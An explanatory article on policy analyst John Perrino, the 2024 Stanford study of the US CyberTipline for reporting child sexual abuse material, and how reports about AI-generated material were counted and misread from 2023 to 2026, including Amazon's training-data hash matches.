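# John Perrino on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and the CyberTipline

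## Perrino's work and the US reporting system up to 2023

John Perrino, a US internet policy analyst, co-wrote *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn et al., 2024), a Stanford report on the CyberTipline, with eight others. The CyberTipline is the central US system for reporting online child sexual exploitation. A nonprofit, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), runs it and passes the reports to police. Most reports concern child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexually explicit images or video of a minor, which US statutes call "child pornography". Perrino and his colleagues warned that AI-generated CSAM would add heavily to the reports that police already struggled to sort. They based this warning on how the system worked in 2023, the last full year before they published, and on the law governing it.

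### Career

Perrino began as a fellow at the Internet Education Foundation, where he helped organize Capitol Hill briefings. He then managed public affairs work on cybersecurity at the Glen Echo Group before joining the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online trust and safety. His biography at the Internet Society, the nonprofit where he now works, gives his Stanford job as policy lead, but the Stanford Cyber Policy Center lists him as a former policy analyst.

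The International Institute of Communications describes Perrino as the Internet Society's US policy lead. His formal title is Senior Policy and Advocacy Expert, which he still held on July 9, 2026. On that date, in *Safety Over Bans*, Perrino (2026) criticized a Texas law that requires people to verify their age before downloading almost any app. He argued that child safety and privacy are compatible goals, and that collecting identity documents from everyone creates new risks while protecting few children.

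### The February 2023 article

Perrino was at Stanford when the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on children's online safety on February 14, 2023. Two days later, in the Tech Policy Press article *Children's Online Safety Bills are the Future?*, Perrino (2023) reported that senators of both parties wanted to narrow Section 230, especially for CSAM. This federal law shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. The EARN IT Act, a bill against online child exploitation that senators had reintroduced the year before, came up more than a dozen times. All the invited witnesses supported such proposals. Perrino pointed out that nobody from industry or the civil rights groups was there to object, and that many civil liberties organizations opposed the EARN IT Act over its potential harm to privacy, security and encrypted messaging.

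The committee's chairman, Dick Durbin, used the occasion to release a draft of another bill, the STOP CSAM Act. Perrino mentioned the draft in one sentence, citing Durbin's claim that it would make reporting CSAM easier for victims and nonprofit groups. He took no position on it at the time, but opposed the bill in 2025.

He wrote more about what he called an alternative path, "safety by design", which regulates the product rather than individual posts. His main example was the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required social media platforms to give users aged 16 and under the strongest privacy and security settings by default, offer parental controls, and let independent researchers study platform data. California had already adopted a safety-by-design law, which the tech industry was challenging in court.

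Perrino doubted that much of this would pass soon. He wrote that rules about content raise First Amendment problems and invite politicization, and he cited Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's remark that the parties disagree about what is wrong with Section 230. Republicans generally want platforms to permit more speech, while Democrats want them to act against more of it. The House and Senate were also split over whether children's privacy should wait for a general privacy law. But Perrino wrote that evidence of the harm was "piling up". The article does not mention AI or the CyberTipline, which any change to CSAM reporting would have to work through.

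### The path of one report

When a user uploads an illegal image to a photo-sharing service, the service may find it because another user complains, a moderator comes across it, or a machine-learning classifier flags it. Services very often find such images through hash matching. Software turns the file into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known CSAM, so the platform never has to hold the original images for comparison.

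Some hashing methods, such as MD5, match only exact copies, so resizing an image defeats them. Perceptual methods, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also catch copies that someone has compressed or slightly altered, but they occasionally produce false matches. Both kinds rely on lists of hashes from images that someone has already found and reviewed. NCMEC adds a file's hash to the main list it shares with platforms only after three staff members have agreed, one after another. A newly made image is not on the list, so hash matching will miss it.

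Turning on such a tool can overwhelm a small company. A nonprofit employee told Grossman and colleagues that at one firm, PhotoDNA produced enough hits in 90 minutes, many of them false, to occupy the existing moderators for eight months.

Once the service learns of the Ohio user's image, it files a report by hand on a web form or through an automated connection. It can attach the image, the user's email address, the messages around the upload, and the IP address the upload came from. The form also has checkboxes for each file, including ones for "File Viewed by Company", potential memes and generative AI. The quality of reports varies greatly. One platform at first sent only the IP addresses users had logged in from, which help police less than the address used for the upload.

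NCMEC then works out where the user is, and sometimes where the victim is. If its analysts are allowed to open the file, they label it with details such as the child's estimated age range and the presence of violence. NCMEC also classifies reports as "actionable" or "informational". An actionable report indicates a past, current or planned act of exploitation. An informational report has too little information to act on, shows no apparent link to exploitation, or contains a familiar image that people are sharing as a joke or in outrage.

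The Ohio report would normally go to an ICAC Task Force, one of 61 regional police bodies for internet crimes against children. The Task Force reviews it and then investigates, hands it to an affiliated local department, or decides not to investigate. Reports that NCMEC cannot tie to an area go to federal agencies. When the user is abroad, the report goes to that country's police, who either have direct access to the system or receive the report through a US Homeland Security attaché. NCMEC supplied the following breakdown for the Office of Justice Programs' *CY 2023 Report to the Committees on Appropriations* (2024), a Justice Department document for Congress.

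| Recipient, 2023 | Actionable | Informational | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ICAC Task Forces | 670,491 | 238,271 | 908,762 |
| Federal agencies | 1,543,016 | 563,284 | 2,106,300 |
| Local police, directly | 1,962 | 16 | 1,978 |
| Police abroad | 16,142,869 | 17,361,989 | 33,504,858 |

The rows add up to slightly more than the number of reports NCMEC received, because a report can go to two agencies when the sender and recipient are in different places.

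### A duty to report, but none to search

Section 2258A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), requires a provider that obtains "actual knowledge" of an apparent CSAM offence to report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. In the version in force in 2023, a knowing and willful failure to report carried a fine of up to $150,000 the first time and up to $300,000 after that. The duty relied on a definition of child pornography that already covered computer-generated images indistinguishable from those of a real minor and images altered to show an identifiable minor. Providers did not have to report enticement or child sex trafficking.

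Two features of the statute explain much of the unevenness police see in reports. First, the contents of a report are "at the sole discretion of the provider", so a company can comply while sending very little. Second, the statute penalizes providers only for failing to report. A moderator looking at an explicit picture of someone who might be 17 or might be 22 has good reason to report it, since a needless report has almost no consequences for the platform. Platforms also had to preserve the contents of each report for 90 days, which Congress extended to one year in May 2024 with the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024).

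Subsection (f) adds that no provider has to monitor its users or scan for offences. In a sense, this exemption keeps the system lawful. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and courts usually consider a search without a warrant unreasonable. The amendment does not apply to private companies that search on their own initiative. If the government compels a company to search, or encourages it strongly enough, the company becomes a government agent for that search and the amendment applies. If the search violates the amendment, the court usually throws out the evidence.

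A law ordering every platform to scan would therefore give defendants an argument for excluding any evidence the scans found. Grossman and colleagues call such a mandate "unconstitutional and self-defeating". Defendants have argued that Section 2258A already makes platforms government agents. Courts have repeatedly rejected this argument, citing subsection (f) and often testimony from platform employees. They have found that companies scan mainly because they want such material off their services, a finding on which tens of millions of reports a year depend.

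### Who may open the file

A second Fourth Amendment rule, the private search doctrine, governs what police may do with the report once it arrives. Without a warrant, they may repeat a search that a private party has already made, but they may not go beyond it. If a moderator opened the Ohio user's image before reporting it, an officer can open it too. If software matched the hash and sent the report without anyone viewing the image, the officer may be the first person to see it, and the doctrine may not cover that search.

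*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) addressed whether the rule also binds NCMEC, a private nonprofit. NCMEC had opened a user's email and four attached images that a platform had reported. Writing for a panel of the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, then-Judge Neil Gorsuch concluded that NCMEC is a governmental entity because of the powers and duties Congress gave it, or, if not, that it had acted as the government's agent. The panel held that opening the email was a warrantless search. A federal trial court in Massachusetts had already treated NCMEC as a government agent in *United States v. Keith* (2013).

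Appeals courts disagree about whether a hash match to a known image is equivalent to someone at the platform having viewed the new file. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that investigators need a warrant to open a file that no one at the platform has opened, even if its hash matches that of a file an employee previously viewed and confirmed as CSAM. The Fifth Circuit in 2018 and the Sixth in 2020 had allowed investigators to open such files without a warrant.

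In practice, the stricter reading is followed well beyond the regions where it is binding. NCMEC no longer opens a file unless the platform has indicated that a person viewed it or that it was publicly available, and many police officers get a warrant first. Gorsuch's panel predicted that police would "struggle not at all" to obtain one. Warrants may be easy to obtain, but waiting for one delays the officer from learning whether the file shows an infant or a meme. Until then, the officer has no good basis for deciding which report to take up first. An empty "File Viewed by Company" box does not prove that nobody viewed the file, because platforms interpret the box differently. Some platforms also leave files unviewed to spare their moderators.

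### The 2023 totals, and what they count

In its *2023 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC counted 36,210,368 reports for the year, up from about 1.1 million in 2014. Members of the public sent 265,542 of them, and platforms sent the rest. The platforms' reports included 105,653,162 files, a little over half of them images and most of the others videos. Users outside the United States accounted for 91.7% of reports, or 92.5% if measured by the number of reports sent to foreign police. NCMEC escalated 63,892 reports, roughly one in 570, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

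These totals reflect the reporting habits of a few companies at least as much as the amount of abuse. More than 1,600 companies had registered to report, but only 245 did so in 2023, and five of them sent over 91% of the reports. Facebook sent 17.8 million reports and Apple sent 267, but Apple's low count is not good evidence that its products are nearly free of CSAM.

The 36 million reports also do not represent 36 million children. Hundreds of reports can concern one offender, and the same picture can circulate for years after police have found the child and made her safe. Platforms submitted about 50 million distinct images and videos in 2023 if only exact copies count as duplicates, or 33.6 million if NCMEC's software also groups files that look alike. Some reported images show adults. The number of reports can also understate the number of children, since one report can contain many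 files and one file can show several children.

NCMEC counts children in a separate database. In 2023 it added 1,986 identified victims and opened 8,160 new series (sets of images) of children not yet identified. These figures do not measure the CyberTipline's success rate, because the database depends on police telling NCMEC about identified victims, whether or not a CyberTipline report led to them. Police have no general obligation to tell NCMEC what became of a report, and mostly they do not. In 2023 federal agencies received 2.1 million reports and gave feedback 465 times.

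The later figures are another reason not to treat the total number of reports as a measure of danger. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, about 41% fewer than in 2023, but the number it escalated as urgent fell by only about a sixth, to more than 53,000.

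## The April 2024 Stanford report and its warning about AI images

The Stanford Internet Observatory published the report on April 22, 2024. Shelby Grossman was the lead author, and her eight co-authors were Elena Cryst, Renée DiResta, Jeffrey Hancock, John Perrino, Riana Pfefferkorn, Sara Shah, Alex Stamos and David Thiel. All nine signed the report, so its findings and forecasts are not Perrino's alone.

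Between July 2023 and March 2024, Grossman and colleagues interviewed 66 people, about a quarter of those they approached. The group included 15 current or former platform employees, 12 people from civil society, eight NCMEC employees, eight people with experience in US law enforcement, seven federal civil servants, five police officers from other countries, four defence lawyers and two prosecutors. The remaining five were a lawyer for victims, a lobbyist and three employees of companies that help foreign police sort reports. The researchers also spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters, where they watched an analyst process reports. When one group criticized another, they raised the criticism with the group concerned, and they interviewed many people two or three times.

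Interviews like these are good evidence of what people find difficult about the system, but weaker evidence of how often each difficulty occurs. The authors did not follow a sample of reports from the platform to the final outcome, and they wrote that only such a study could show what happens to most reports. All but one of the US officers interviewed specialized in crimes against children, so the authors may have understated the trouble that less experienced departments have. The platforms that agreed to talk were already making some effort to find CSAM. Telegram, which the authors named as an important platform that did not search for it, sent no reports in 2023.

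### Two reports that look alike

The Stanford paper's main finding concerned triage, the decision about which CyberTipline reports to investigate first. Police had complained for years about the number of reports, and the paper did not present that as a discovery. Grossman explained the triage problem on the day of publication in Moderated Content's *Stanford Internet Observatory’s CyberTipline Report*, an episode of a Stanford podcast for which Perrino provided research and editorial help. Two reports may each describe one user uploading one image. If police investigate both, the first may lead nowhere, while the second exposes someone who is abusing a child and who is usually careful but slipped up once. An officer could not have known from the reports which one to investigate first.

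*Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) illustrates the problem with an imaginary Task Force detective who arrives at work to find eight new reports. The first two each concern a single decades-old picture. The detective recognizes both pictures and knows the children in them are now adults whom police have already helped. The uploaders' names are probably false. Reports like these rarely lead to anything more, but the detective cannot rule out that one of the uploaders is abusing a child.

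One investigation that began with a single uploaded image ended in five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his own son for abuse. An officer interviewed for the report said that many of his big cases came from single-file reports with the lowest priority rating. Officers often start with names they recognize, such as registered sex offenders, or with people in positions of trust, such as teachers. One interviewee questioned this practice, because a person unknown to police is an unknown risk and should perhaps come first. A single Task Force detective may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, so most decisions have to be quick.

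Estimates of the share of reports that lead to an arrest in the United States range from 5% to 7.6%. John Pizzuro gave the lower figure in testimony to a House subcommittee in September 2023, and an officer gave the higher one in an interview with the authors that December. Both estimates cover only reports sent to ICAC Task Forces, not all 36 million reports that NCMEC received worldwide.

The arrest rate is also a poor measure of how many abusers police miss. Nobody knows what share of reports would lead police to someone abusing a child if they investigated every one, though the interviewees tended to think it was more than 5%. Some reports need no arrest. For example, when a child has taken and shared the picture, police may only need to contact the child. One Task Force officer estimated that 3.8% of his state's reports in 2022 led police to rescue a child or to reach a victim of sextortion,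 which is blackmail with sexual images.

### Why police cannot tell them apart

Many platforms leave useful information out of their reports. According to the Stanford report, a useful submission identifies the offender or the victim, includes the file itself and not only its hash, gives the IP address used for the upload, and states when the incident happened and in which time zone. The form has many other fields, most of them optional, and platform staff often do not know which ones matter. NCMEC offers new platforms an introductory call but will not put its advice in writing. Its staff feared that defence lawyers would use a written guide to argue that NCMEC was telling platforms what to report, which could turn the platforms into government agents. Platforms often lose the advice when the employee who took the call leaves.

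One platform did not realize how poor its reports were until it heard it would be on NCMEC's public list of companies whose reports lacked usable information. Its AI tool had been automatically submitting many files that were not CSAM. NCMEC had raised the issue before, but its email was so kind that the staff did not grasp how serious the problem was.

Police disagree about how bad the reports are. An officer in a local department called 90% of those he received "garbage", even though his Task Force had already judged them worth sending to him. An officer in a well-resourced department thought very few were truly unusable. Money probably explains part of the difference, since a department with more staff can do more with a report that contains little information.

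Memes waste officers' time even when the form is otherwise complete. Some joke images meet the legal definition of CSAM, so platforms must report them, although the people sharing them usually mean no harm and police rarely pursue them. If the platform ticks the "Potential Meme" box, NCMEC marks the report as informational and the Task Force can ignore it. Many platforms do not tick the box consistently. When it is left unticked, an officer needs several minutes to close the report, or much longer if the officer gets a warrant before discovering the meme. One platform kept reporting a particular meme after NCMEC had told the platform that it did not consider the image CSAM.

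Unviewed files cause the longest delays because of the warrant rule. According to figures NCMEC gave the authors, Task Forces received 591,917 actionable reports with at least one file attached in 2023. In 40% of these, the platform had not marked any file as viewed or publicly available. The authors heard of no judge refusing a warrant to open such files, and some Task Forces request one warrant for hundreds of reports at once.

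NCMEC could supply some of the missing clues if it had more engineers. It cannot match the technology industry's salaries, and platforms often hire its staff away. NCMEC had commissioned software to compare the IP addresses in reports with addresses that people use to trade CSAM on file-sharing networks. A match would give police a reason to choose one of two similar reports over the other. The software was ready in the fall of 2020, but NCMEC had not connected it to the CyberTipline when the Stanford report came out.

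The system for linking related reports was also limited. A platform may send a new report each time the same person tries to upload a file, and Belgian police once received more than 500 reports about one offender in five months. NCMEC's automated linking, which police began to see in 2021, recognized only exact matches, so a suspended user who came back with one digit changed in his username would look like a new person. NCMEC also could not rent more powerful software from commercial cloud services, because the law limited NCMEC's liability for holding CSAM but not the cloud providers' liability.

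### What AI images would change

The authors devoted about one of the report's 82 pages to AI. People with basic technical skills had recently become able to make photorealistic CSAM, and the authors warned that millions of such images could reach the CyberTipline. They had no count of AI-related reports from which to project this number, and based their argument on how the system handles images that are new to it.

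Most of the system's shortcuts work only for images that have appeared before. NCMEC can often use a hash match to tell which series a file belongs to and whether police have already found the child. Software can also group near-copies so one decision covers thousands of reports. Neither shortcut works for a newly generated image that resembles nothing else in the queue, so someone has to examine it individually.

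NCMEC had recently received a million reports in one day for the first time. It coped because almost all of them concerned one meme, so its software could group them. Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook and Yahoo, said in The Star's *Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline* (2024) that clearing the backlog still took weeks. The Stanford authors judged that a million different AI images would be unmanageable with the technology and procedures NCMEC then had. At one minute per image, one analyst would need about 16,700 hours to review them, or roughly eight years of full-time work.

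On the podcast, Stamos went further, saying such a day would destroy the CyberTipline. He reasoned that even a hundred million reports would contain only a couple of hundred thousand unique images. NCMEC's own figures contradict him. Even with look-alikes grouped, platforms sent it 33.6 million distinct files in 2023, or about 92,000 a day. A million in one day would be about eleven times that average, a severe overload but a smaller jump than Stamos implied. NCMEC also forwards most reports automatically without analysing them, so many of those files took no analyst time. The joint report's narrower claim, that NCMEC could not handle a million unrelated images with its existing tools, is easier to defend.

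The harm to children would come mainly through victim identification, the work of finding out who and where a child in an image is. An unfamiliar picture may mean that someone is abusing a child now, so investigators search it for clues to the place and the people. If AI generated the picture, they may spend time looking for a child who does not exist instead of helping a real one. They could also mistake a real child for an AI-generated one. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) points out that AI alterations to a photograph of real abuse can hide details that investigators need to find the child.

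Police cannot avoid the problem by leaving all AI images until last. NCMEC told Grossman and colleagues that it had needed to escalate numerous AI-related reports. In some, the offender had made sexual images from photographs of a real child he had access to. In others, offenders were using generated images for sextortion. An officer therefore cannot judge how urgent a report is just from knowing that AI produced the image. He also needs to know whether it shows a real child and whether the user can reach that child.

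News coverage gave AI more prominence than the report did. Evelyn Douek, the Stanford law professor who co-hosts Moderated Content, said nearly every headline she had seen was about generative AI, although most of the report dealt with older problems. Stamos took some of the blame. He said he had pushed AI in press interviews because that was how to get a report into the New York Times, and because people had complained about the CyberTipline for a decade without result. He also maintained that the danger was real, and made his own prediction that AI-generated CSAM would be the norm within five years. The nine authors wrote only that the wave would come "over the next several years".

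### Recommendations to platforms, NCMEC and police

Few of the recommendations are specific to AI. Most would help an officer judge any unfamiliar image, whether photographed or computer-generated.

The authors asked platforms to fill in the important fields, automatically where possible, and to audit their reports regularly. A platform should tick "File Viewed by Company" only if a person looked at that particular file, not just a matching copy. It should tick "Generative AI" whenever it suspects AI, since NCMEC's technical instructions require only belief, not proof. The authors also recommended provenance standards, shared methods for recording where an image came from and how it was made. These would work best for images from companies that follow the standards, since a person making CSAM in private has little reason to keep an honest record.

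The authors particularly emphasized staff investigators, who can examine a suspicious account in depth instead of forwarding a single file. Police praised the detailed reports that such teams produce. Small platforms can seldom afford a team, and 41% of the platforms that reported in 2023 sent 20 reports or fewer. For small platforms, the authors suggested the Tech Coalition, an industry group whose cheapest membership costs $10,000 a year, and they asked the group to consider offering guidance to platforms that cannot pay. *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, the Stanford Internet Observatory's own summary, added that a nonprofit other than NCMEC should publish a list of the key fields. This would give platforms written advice that did not come from NCMEC, which the courts treat as part of the government.

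The authors wanted NCMEC to use money from Congress to hire more engineers at better salaries, and to borrow others from technology companies for six to twelve months at a time. The engineers would improve the linking of related reports, connect the file-sharing software and add a proper field for chat messages, which matter most in sextortion cases. The authors also wanted NCMEC to publish hashes of legal images that platforms keep reporting by mistake, such as pictures of people it has confirmed were adults. They wanted it to tell every platform at least once a year which parts of the platform's reports were useful, because some small platforms had never received any feedback and found this discouraging.

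The Stanford report's main recommendation for police was that every local department affiliate with its ICAC Task Force, which trains officers for free and sends them reports to investigate. The number of affiliates had grown since 2016, but some departments had left. They were short of staff, and some feared lawsuits. In one case, police took six months to arrest a foster parent after the Task Force received NCMEC's report, and the resulting lawsuit was settled for $10.5 million. The Stanford report also recommended that police chiefs give these crimes higher priority and that officers tell platforms more about what happened to their reports.

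The authors acknowledged that several of these changes have drawbacks. If platform employees viewed every file, police could sort reports faster, but platforms would report more slowly and more employees would have to look at abuse. The authors therefore left the choice to platforms and asked only that they mark the box accurately. Cloud services could help NCMEC detect AI images on a large scale, but an outside company might then have access to pictures of abused children. Writing feedback would leave officers less time for other cases. The authors more firmly supported automatic translation, which NCMEC had avoided for fear of errors. They thought the benefit to foreign police, some of whom were already pasting reports into online translators, outweighed that risk.

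NCMEC responded cautiously, saying in a statement quoted by The Star that it looked forward to "exploring the recommendations internally and with key stakeholders". In January 2026, Pfefferkorn urged NCMEC in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* to replace the single "Generative AI" box. A platform might tick the box for a generated image, for a written request for one, or for known CSAM of a real child that it had found in AI training data. That ambiguity had already misled the public about later report counts. NCMEC replied that it was at an early stage of modernizing its reporting system, which would take several years, and that the quality of reports would still depend on the information platforms chose to give.

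### The incentive to report everything

Techdirt's *Our Online Child Abuse Reporting System Is Overwhelmed*, a commentary on the report, agreed that NCMEC needed money and better technology but considered platforms' incentives more important than either. The law penalizes platforms only for failing to report, so they send in too many reports. This burdens the people who have to sort them and harms any child whose case they reach too late.

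Grossman and colleagues had themselves compared this pattern to a game of hot potato. Platforms pass doubtful material to NCMEC, which passes it to police, because nobody wants to have withheld a report that could have saved a child. Yet their recommendations leave the penalties for under-reporting in place and add none for careless reports. They wrote that no interviewee had proposed exempting memes from the reporting duty, because an exemption might hide an important case. Techdirt's criticism is fair, but Techdirt also conceded there was no easy solution.

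Ticking the "Generative AI" box also takes effort and brings the platform no obvious benefit, and a wrong tick could lead police to set aside a photograph of a real child in danger. Ó Ciardha and colleagues list fear of this mistake among the likely reasons why platforms leave AI images unlabelled, along with heavy workloads and a lack of technical evidence. *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a follow-up study published by the Stanford Cyber Policy Center in May 2025, drew on 52 interviews and found that mainstream platforms reported the CSAM they discovered without systematically trying to determine whether AI had made it. Frontline staff believed that AI-generated material was still uncommon on their platforms, and the job of identifying it fell to NCMEC and the police.

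## What AI-related reports contained, 2024 to 2026

NCMEC began counting reports connected to generative AI in 2023 and found about 4,700 that year, roughly one in every 7,700 reports it received. The count rose to 67,000 in 2024 and to 485,000 in the first half of 2025. By September 2025 it had passed a million, according to NBC News' *The AI child exploitation crisis is here*. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, and none of Amazon's concerned an AI-generated image, although the increase resembled the wave that Perrino and his co-authors had forecast in April 2024.

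### The Amazon reports

The New York Times published the total of 485,000 reports in July 2025, under a headline about AI-generated images "flooding the internet". Amazon had filed 380,000 of them. A day later the newspaper added a correction to explain that the total also covered attempts to create such material. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* pointed out that the correction still misdescribed most of the reports.

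Amazon had been collecting images and videos from the public web to train its AI models. Before training, it compared their hashes with those of known CSAM, removed the possible matches and reported them. A Bloomberg investigation revealed this in January 2026, and The Star republished it as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports involved AI-generated material. It had also set its software to accept loose matches to avoid missing anything, which produced many false positives.

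Without Amazon's 380,000 reports, the total for the half-year falls by 78%, to 105,000. OpenAI filed about 75,000 of these, which leaves 30,000 from everyone else.

Most of Amazon's matches were not CSAM. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) said that human reviewers had checked the 1,098,047 training-data reports it filed during 2025. The reviewers confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, and Amazon retracted the other 99.6%. If the same rate held in the first half of the year, about 1,500 of the 380,000 reports concerned CSAM of any kind.

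The correct matches were of little use to police either. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports included neither the file nor its hash. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that Amazon gave almost no information about where the material came from or whether it was still online. Amazon has since sent NCMEC the web addresses it could find for the confirmed files.

### What remained in 2025

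NCMEC first published a full-year figure on March 31, 2026, when *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counted 1.5 million AI-related reports, including 1.1 million from Amazon. By August, after Amazon's retraction, NCMEC's web page of running totals, *Generative AI (GAI)*, put the number at more than 400,000. The child safety institute Childlight was using the lower total in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025*.

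| What the 2025 reports concerned | Count in March 2026 | Count by August 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Amazon's training-data matches | 1.1 million | not listed |
| CSAM that companies said they found in training data | 12,000+ | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ | 7,000+ |
| Users attempting to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ | 30,000+ |
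| Users applying AI to a CSAM file, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000+ | 145,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ | 3,000+ |
| AI involved, but unclear how | 133,000+ | 200,000+ |
| Total | 1.5 million | 400,000+ |

The categories in the March version added up to about 70,000 less than the total. The later version lists more unclear reports, which closes that gap.

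NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* combines three of these categories into 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI CSAM, a little under 1% of the year's 21.3 million reports. Most of the 182,000 involve a user who put an existing CSAM file into an AI tool. NCMEC's wording ("engage or alter") does not make clear whether the tool produced a new image, though police still have good reason to investigate such a user, and the file may show a real child. Only the 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM, about one in 3,000 of all reports, clearly concern finished AI images. The true number of such reports is probably higher, because half of the 400,000 AI-related reports do not show how AI was involved.

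In January 2026 McNulty said that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". Pfefferkorn concluded from this that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM. She was right about the 380,000 reports behind the July headlines. But NCMEC's later figures fit poorly with McNulty's remark, unless McNulty meant only reports about training data. Even without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is about six times the 2024 total, which included them.

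NCMEC's *Briefly*, a policy summary on AI services, attributes part of the rise in 2024 to more AI companies filing reports and to companies starting to report text prompts and uploads as well as finished images. Fernández (2026), head of government affairs for the Americas at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, told Grassley that the company had filed over 135,000 CyberTipline reports in 2025 and another 127,000 by April 22, 2026. More abuse, more users or better detection could each explain the increase, and he did not say how many of the reports concerned AI-generated images.

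### What the checkbox can mean

Platforms have been able to mark files as AI-generated on the CyberTipline form since October 2023. In practice, according to Pfefferkorn and Bloomberg, an AI-related report may concern any of the following:

- an image or video that someone made or altered with AI
- a written request for such an image, whether or not the tool produced one
- an existing CSAM file that a user uploaded as part of a prompt
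- a possible match to known CSAM in a company's training data
- a sexually explicit conversation with a chatbot

The platform can explain which it means in a free-text box, but a company filing thousands of automated reports may leave the box blank. Reports that do concern AI images can also contain different numbers of them. In the first half of 2024, NCMEC found more than 20,000 AI-generated CSAM files in about 7,000 AI-related reports.

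Pfefferkorn blames both Amazon and the form. NCMEC designed the form, and its staff had told her and Grossman by February 2025 that platforms meant different things by the box. Yet when NCMEC wrote that autumn about an "alarming increase" in AI-related reports, it did not break down the number or explain the ambiguity. Pfefferkorn also noted that the form lacks a dedicated field for the identifier of a hash match, a field that would have helped show what Amazon had found.

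NCMEC replied that Amazon had chosen not to give detail, and that NCMEC had learned of the false positives only that month. Amazon defended itself in a statement to Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*), saying it had told NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would lack the information needed for action. Amazon also helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board.

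Amazon bears more of the blame for the 2025 misunderstanding. It knew that its matching was loose and that none of the files were AI-generated, and it could have said so in a standard sentence on every report. But Pfefferkorn's criticism of the form applies beyond Amazon. The remaining 200,000 unclear reports suggest that other companies also leave out how AI was involved, and separate boxes would make it easier to specify AI's role. NCMEC says the upgrade of its reporting system will support clearer and more detailed reports.

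### The May 2025 study

Grossman and Pfefferkorn had looked into labelling before the Amazon figures became public. For the May 2025 study, which Perrino did not co-write, researchers interviewed 52 people between June 2024 and February 2025, including eight platform employees, three NCMEC employees and six current or former police officers. Pfefferkorn wrote in Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* that platforms were generally confident they could detect AI-generated CSAM but did not consistently label it when reporting it. NCMEC employees confirmed receiving unlabelled AI-generated files.

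The platform employees' belief that such material was still rare is weak evidence, because there were only eight of them and their companies were not systematically separating AI images from photographs. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, the study also found that legal risk was deterring AI companies from testing whether their own models would produce CSAM.

Much of the study concerned schools, where some students had used "nudify" apps to turn ordinary photographs of classmates into fake nudes. The researchers used public records requests to get files on incidents at five schools in four districts in Texas, California, Washington and New Jersey. Some interviewees had never heard of such an incident, while others thought there were many.

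Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reported that most schools did not warn students about the apps or train teachers to respond. Some were slow to report incidents to the authorities, partly because state laws are often unclear about whether teachers must report a fake nude as abuse. She was sceptical of prosecuting the children responsible and preferred options such as counselling and education. The researchers found the five schools through news coverage and interviewed one teacher and no school leaders, so their findings on schools are more useful for understanding what goes wrong after an incident than for judging how most schools would handle one.

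### The burden on NCMEC and police

Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while platforms labelled just over 11,000. NCMEC's figure is the closest thing to a count of AI images in the CyberTipline, but it is probably too low because analysts leave many reported files unopened for legal reasons. It is still small compared with the 14.6 million files of all kinds that NCMEC labelled in 2025 alone.

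When an AI image arrives without a label, someone at NCMEC or in the police has to work out whether it shows a real child. NCMEC says AI images divert resources from investigations meant to rescue children from ongoing abuse, and NBC News described AI as complicating police work. Neither statement shows how many hours investigators lose.

AI images can also lead police to children in danger. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM, and in many of these cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to the child. These cases support the 2024 argument that police cannot simply leave AI images until last.

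AI has also made sextortion easier. Lauren Coffren, who heads NCMEC's Exploited Children Division, told a Senate committee that an offender no longer has to trick a child into sending a nude picture (*Testimony of Lauren Coffren*, 2025). He can make a fake nude from an ordinary social media photograph and threaten the child with that. Coffren said members of the public had sent 75 reports of AI used in financial sextortion in the first half of 2025. That number is small, but victims or people close to them may be too ashamed to report.

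The overload the Stanford researchers feared had not happened by the end of 2025. Total reports fell by more than 15 million in 2024, to 20.5 million, and were only slightly higher in 2025. Coffren attributed part of the fall to a new "bundling" feature that lets platforms combine reports of viral material. Even allowing for bundling, reports fell by 7 million. NCMEC attributed this to less reporting by a handful of platforms and to the spread of end-to-end encryption, which prevents companies from seeing what users send.

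The authors mainly worried about a flood of images that software could not group with others, so the number of distinct files is a better test of their concern than the number of reports. Platforms sent about 21 million unique images and videos in 2025, down from at least 33.6 million in 2023. But encryption may be hiding some of the material, and the authors expected the flood to build over several years.

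Evidence from outside the CyberTipline suggests that AI-generated CSAM is increasing. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, counts images and videos that its analysts have assessed, so its numbers do not depend on a checkbox. Its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) counted 8,029 AI-generated images and videos showing realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, still a small share of the IWF's reports. The IWF found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

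### Which recommendations platforms and NCMEC carried out

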